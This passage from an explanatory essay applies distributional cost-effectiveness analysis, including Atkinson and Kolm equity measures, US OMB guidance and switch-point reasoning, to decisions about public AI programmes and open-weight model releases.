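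The method also counts the health lost when money is diverted from other treatments. Standard screening would cost £72 million over the lifetimes of a million people. At £20,000 per healthy year, that money would have bought 3,600 healthy years through other treatments, so Asaria and colleagues subtracted those years from the gains. They spread the loss equally over the population, an assumption they describe as convenient but not based on evidence.

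No screening was the most equal option on every measure calculated, because people in better-off areas were more likely to use the test. It was also the worst option for total health. Screening with a reminder to everyone made some subgroups healthier than no screening did and left none less healthy, but anyone who looked only at the gap between groups would have rejected it.

The choice between the two reminders was harder because reminding everyone produced about 1,000 more healthy years per million people, or roughly nine hours per person, while the targeted reminder left less inequality. Asaria and colleagues found that the targeted reminder is the better choice if aversion to inequality, measured by a number called *ε* (epsilon), is above 8. Research with members of the English public had estimated their *ε* at about 10.95, which favours the targeted reminder.

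This result depends on who loses the treatments displaced by screening. When Asaria and colleagues assumed that the least healthy group bore the whole loss, and set *ε* to 30, a very high value, not screening became the best option. The question of who bears the loss also applies to AI spending, for example when computing time for AI projects displaces other research.

In 2020 Cookson, Griffin and two colleagues published a handbook on distributional cost-effectiveness analysis. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age* (Cookson, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) discusses a review of 54 studies, of which 78% reported that a programme reduced unfair inequality and 6% that it increased it. Cookson and colleagues suspect publication bias, and it would be surprising if health programmes really had such a good record. *Methodological heterogeneity and equity challenges of distributional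 cost-effectiveness analysis in healthcare* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter search up to August 2025 and found only 28 studies, so the method is still uncommon even in its own field.

### The Atkinson measure

To compare a larger total with a fairer distribution, Asaria and colleagues use a formula from the economist Anthony Atkinson. It gives the equally distributed equivalent (EDE), which is the score that would be just as good as the actual distribution if every group had it:

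EDE = [(1/*n*) Σ *h*^(1−*ε*)]^(1/(1−*ε*))

*h* is each group's outcome, *n* is the number of groups, and Σ sums over all the groups, which are the same size. When *ε* is 0, the EDE is the ordinary average, and inequality doesn't matter. As *ε* rises, the EDE falls towards the outcome of the worst-off group. When *ε* is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so analysts use the geometric mean instead. The gap between the average and the EDE is what someone with that *ε* would give up, per person, for complete equality.

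In this example with invented figures, five income groups, from poorest to richest, score 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 on a measure of well-being. The government can do nothing or choose one of three AI programmes. Programme 1 suits people who already have good equipment and schooling. Programme 2 mostly helps the poorest. Programme 3 gives everyone equal access to a tool that lowers each group's score by 2 points.

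| | Group scores, poorest to richest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 70.0 |
| Programme 1 | 60, 66, 72, 79, 85 | 72.4 |
| Programme 2 | 64, 68, 71, 75, 80 | 71.6 |
| Programme 3 | 58, 63, 68, 73, 78 | 68.0 |

The arithmetic is easiest when *ε* is 2, because the EDE is then the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. For programme 1, the average of 1/60, 1/66, 1/72, 1/79 and 1/85 is 0.01403, which gives an EDE of 71.3. The same steps give 71.2 for programme 2, so someone with this degree of inequality aversion still slightly prefers programme 1.

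| EDE when *ε* is | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 70.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 68.9 | 66.4 |
| Programme 1 | 72.4 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 70.8 | 67.1 |
| Programme 2 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 69.4 |
| Programme 3 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 64.3 |

Programme 2 overtakes programme 1 when *ε* reaches about 2.356, where both have an EDE of 71.10. Moving from programme 1 to programme 2 gives the two poorest groups 6 points in total and takes 10 from the other three. The move is worthwhile only if a point for the poorer groups counts, on average, at least about 1.7 times as much as a point for the rest. When *ε* is 2.356, a point for a group at 60 counts roughly twice as much as a point for a group at 80. A minister choosing between the programmes will find these relative weights much more useful than the value of *ε* alone.

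Programme 3 is worse than doing nothing at every value of *ε*, because every group scores lower under it and the EDE always falls when every group's score falls. Even someone who cared only about the poorest group would prefer doing nothing, since that group scores 58 under programme 3 and 60 without it. Equal access has not made the outcomes more equal either, as the gap between the richest and poorest groups is still 20 points.

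These scores leave out third-party harm. Suppose that programme 1 also makes fraud cheaper, and that the fraud lowers the scores of the two poorest groups by 2 points each. The programme's scores become 58, 64, 72, 79 and 85, and its average drops to 71.6, the same as programme 2's. Programme 2 is then the better choice if inequality matters at all, and equally good if it doesn't. Ministers could agree on programme 2 without settling the right value of *ε*, once they added the harm estimate missing from step 3.

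Atkinson's formula works only for outcomes with a true zero, such as income or years of life. Many of the trials in schools reported standard deviations from an average, which have no such zero, and adding 100 to every score would change the value of *ε* at which programme 2 overtakes programme 1. Asaria and colleagues also use a measure from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that depends on the differences between scores and not on their ratios:

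EDE = −(1/*α*) log[(1/*n*) Σ e^(−*αh*)]

Here *α* (alpha) measures aversion to inequality. Programme 2 overtakes programme 1 when *α* reaches about 0.033. For any value of *α*, programme 3 is exactly 2 points worse than doing nothing.

### American rules on costs, benefits and distribution

Since 1993, an executive order has required American federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's office, explains how in Circular A-4.

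Under the 2003 version, agencies were to describe distributional effects separately from the total, so that officials could weigh both. That matches steps 2 to 4 quite well. Robinson, who has worked on such assessments for over 40 years, writes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025) that many agencies ignored this instruction. Distributional analysis is often missing, she writes, and many analyses of major regulations lack even reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs.

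The Biden administration's replacement, OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), explained in much more detail how to do a distributional analysis, including how to choose groups and how to trace who really bears a cost. But it offered this as guidance for agencies "when they choose to do so", which is weaker than the 2003 wording. It also let them give more weight to gains and losses for poorer people. The weight for an income group is

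*w* = (group's median income ÷ national median income)^(−1.4)

A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.6, and one with twice the median gets about 0.38. Suppose a rule gives a household in the richer group $100 and costs one in the poorer group $20. The unweighted total is a gain of $80, but the weighted total is a loss of about $15. An agency that used the weights also had to publish the unweighted figure.

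According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), and OMB did so in February.

The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours regulation, regretted the loss because the revisions were meant to correct underestimates of benefits and show who gained and lost. Others had doubts about the method. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) examines the modelling and data problems that the changes raised. *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist's peer review of the draft, treats estimates for separate groups as a complement to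 the overall analysis, so that officials can weigh both. The 2003 version allows that approach, so the reversal removed the weights and the detailed advice but left agencies free to carry out both analyses.

The same order requires agencies to name at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and it set a 2025 target for the total cost of new rules that was well below zero. Because the target leaves out benefits, the cost of a rule that kept a dangerous AI product off the market would count against the target however much harm the rule prevented, unless the rule was exempt, for example on national security grounds.

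Circular A-4 covers regulations, but most policies that widen access to AI are spending, such as public compute or school subscriptions. Its companion, Circular A-94, covers federal investments. The Biden administration had updated this too, but in April 2025 OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* restored the 1992 version. Spending attracts much less argument than regulation. Robinson counts 4,492 public comments on the draft of A-4 and 50 on the draft of A-94, and thinks one likely reason is that regulations impose costs directly on companies, which protest. A subsidy for AI has no obvious opponent like this, so an official analysis of its harms matters more.

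### Rules on AI impact assessments

OMB has separate rules for AI that federal agencies use themselves. Its March 2024 memo came closest to requiring analyses of both harm and distribution. For any AI that could affect people's safety or rights, an agency had to state the expected benefits and risks, and could not use the system unless the benefits outweighed the risks, according to *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Someone independent had to check that conclusion, according to the legal news site National Law Review. The draft also included tasks to ensure that AI advanced equity, dignity and fairness, as the Center for American Progress (2023), a left-leaning think tank, noted in its comments. The final version kept a duty to look for discrimination.

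The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025, but agencies must still assess "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that help decide who gets housing, credit or a job. Another law firm's summary, Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, lists what agencies must assess, including the intended purpose, expected benefit, model performance and continuing impacts. The assessments focus on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, according to the consultancy ML Strategies (2025).

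Neither memo required a full breakdown of gains and losses by group. A discrimination check tests whether a system treats similar people differently, which is only part of step 4. A benefits system could apply the same rule to everyone and still do most of its harm to disabled claimants. Both memos also covered only the government's own use of AI. They would require an assessment if an agency wanted a chatbot to screen benefit claims, but not for giving the same chatbot to millions of pupils or companies.

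The European Union's AI Act requires certain organizations, including many public bodies, to assess effects on fundamental rights before they use high-risk AI. They must list the groups that the system is likely to affect and the specific risks to each, but they don't have to estimate its benefits. An official could therefore complete the assessment without learning whether the system's benefits outweigh its harms. None of these rules requires both a net-benefit analysis and a distributional one.

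### Risks with no agreed probability

Critics can fairly say that step 3 is impossible. Nobody can agree on the probability that an open-weight model will help someone cause a disaster, and without that probability we can't calculate the expected harm to subtract.

People can often agree on a decision without agreeing on a probability. In its 2023 circular, OMB recommended looking for "switch points", the values at which the best option changes. Suppose that officials can let a developer release a model's weights now or require a year of testing first. If the model is harmless, releasing it now brings 20 units of benefit and releasing it after the tests brings 18. If it is dangerous, releasing it does 100 units of irreversible harm. Let *p* be the chance that it is dangerous, and assume that the tests would always detect the danger. The expected value of releasing it now is 20(1 − *p*) −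 100*p*, and that of testing first is 18(1 − *p*). Testing is better whenever *p* is above about 2%, so someone who puts the danger at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both want the tests.

The answer changes if the developer can undo the release. If it could switch the model off after 10 units of harm, testing first would be better only when *p* was above about 17%. This is the reason for staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few partners, then to customers through an app it can monitor, and releases the weights last or not at all. Each stage produces evidence while the developer can still stop the release. OMB similarly advised regulatory agencies to consider the value of waiting for information where harm is irreversible.

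If the tests miss half of all dangerous models, the 2% rises to about 4%, which is still low. But a year of cautious use will almost certainly reveal nothing about a disaster expected once a century. For harms like that, testers have to measure what the model can do, as Britain's AI Security Institute does with simulated attacks, instead of waiting to see how people use it.

Where even a switch point is too speculative, OMB allowed agencies to present several plausible scenarios without stating their likelihood. It also warned that a worst case alone is of limited use. An analyst who presents only the pandemic or only the cured patients leaves out most of what a minister needs to know.

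### Harms that do not share a scale

A wrongful arrest, a lost job and a lower exam score are different kinds of harm, and putting a price on each can seem absurd or offensive. An EDE formula makes this problem worse because it needs a single number for each group.

The analyst can often avoid the problem by listing each harm in its own column and checking whether one option is at least as good as another in every column. Asaria and colleagues used rules of this kind to eliminate two of their four screening options before anyone had to choose a value for *ε*. Programme 3 fails the same test when compared with doing nothing. Similarly, if one of two facial recognition systems produces more correct matches and fewer false ones for every ethnic group, a police force can choose between them without deciding how many arrests would justify detaining one innocent person.

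If no option is better in every column, officials have to choose, and the analyst can at least describe the trade-off in its natural units. "This setting finds 40 more suspects a year and wrongly flags 25 more people, 20 of them Black" (the figures are invented) is clearer than a net benefit in pounds. The analyst can also report the uncertainty in each column separately. *Uncertainty Analysis in Intervention Impact on Health Inequality for Resource Allocation Decisions* (Yang, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) compares ways to help people stop smoking, and shows how to report the probability that a programme raises total health separately from the probability that it reduces inequality. A minister might well act on a 90% chance of the first and a 55% chance of the second, but a single score would hide the difference.

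Some people will object even to this because they think certain harms should never be traded off. Someone who believes the police must never scan a lawful protest can set that as a limit on the options before the analysis starts. The analysis then shows what is given up by keeping the limit, which those people may consider irrelevant but others will want to know.

### Politics inside the weights

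An *ε* of 2.3 selects programme 1 and an *ε* of 2.4 selects programme 2, so a minister who wanted programme 2 could ask for 2.4 and present the result as a calculation. The choice of *ε* is political, but leaving out the weights would also be a political choice. OMB pointed out that the ordinary sum uses weights too, since it counts a dollar as worth the same to everybody. That equal weighting also rests on a disputed view about fairness.

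American agencies already depart from valuing benefits by what each person would pay. They normally use the same value for reducing the risk of death whatever a person's income, although richer people would pay more for the same reduction. The Office of Management and Budget described this as a form of income weighting that had long been part of the traditional method.

Ministers also can't settle the matter by looking up the correct *ε*. OMB's 1.4 is an estimate of how much less an extra dollar means to people as their income rises, and the English figure of 10.95 reflects people's views on unequal health. Programme 1 wins with 1.4 and programme 2 wins with 10.95, but nobody derived either number for well-being scores like these. Values of *ε* don't transfer easily between health and income, because health varies much less. With 10.95, a point for a group at 60 counts about 23 times as much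 as a point for a group at 80, but a dollar for someone on a tenth of the median income would count billions of times as much as a dollar for someone on the median.

The best safeguard is to publish the table of group scores before applying any weights, then give the value of *ε* at which the decision changes. Readers who know that programme 2 is preferred when *ε* is above 2.356 can apply their own view. A new government with different views can change the weights without redoing the estimates. It also helps to fix the groups and the range of *ε* before seeing the results, as designers of good trials do with their measures of success.

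The choice of which inequalities count as unfair is at least as political. Asaria and colleagues tested every combination of deprivation, ethnicity and sex as sources of unfair inequality. If differences due to deprivation count as fair, sending the reminder to everyone ranks best at every level of inequality aversion they tried. An analysis of AI policy would involve similar choices. Some people would say that a gap between those who chose to learn a tool and those who did not is fair, and others would answer that those who did not learn it had no time.

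### Proof and the status quo

The last objection is that this procedure favours doing nothing. Advocates of a new policy have to show a benefit at steps 2 and 3, while existing arrangements continue unexamined. That caution harms people who have no doctor or teacher. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation about the spread of powerful models, Kembery (2024) takes the risks seriously but warns that over-regulation based on scarce information could also have unethical consequences.

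The procedure should not have this effect if the analyst does step 1 properly, because that step treats the alternative the same way as the policy. Doing nothing about rural clinics also affects users and third parties and carries a risk of rare disasters, and all of these belong in the table. The analysis compares best estimates and does not require proof. A decision can be right even when the evidence is weak, as a clinic's decision to keep using the cheap AI tool from the Kenyan trials would be.

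The amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could correct it. A chatbot subscription for adults needs little evidence because the buyer can cancel it. Compulsory use in primary schools needs more, and releasing the weights of a model that can break into computer networks needs the most.

A burden of proof can favour either side. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights wanted protections tied to demonstrated harms, which would put the burden on anyone who wants to restrict a release. Once weights are public, that rule favours keeping them public, just as requiring proof of benefit before release favours withholding them. Withholding a model has only a temporary effect in any case. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, so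 a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $100,000 by then.

For reversible policies, a trial period avoids most of the dilemma, because some people get any benefit straight away and everyone learns whether the policy helps. Febrizio and colleagues note that OMB added a passage encouraging pilot projects to its final 2023 circular, but that passage was lost with the rest. Trials tend to become permanent, though, as Estonia's school programme and the NAIRR pilot suggest.

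A government can guard against this by setting the conditions for ending or extending the programme in the first contract. For the school subscription, it could choose the first schools by lottery and commission outside evaluators to compare their pupils with those in the other schools. The contract would state what gain, and for which groups of pupils, would justify an extension. It would also lapse if the evaluators had not reported by a fixed date, so both the supplier and the ministry would want them to finish.
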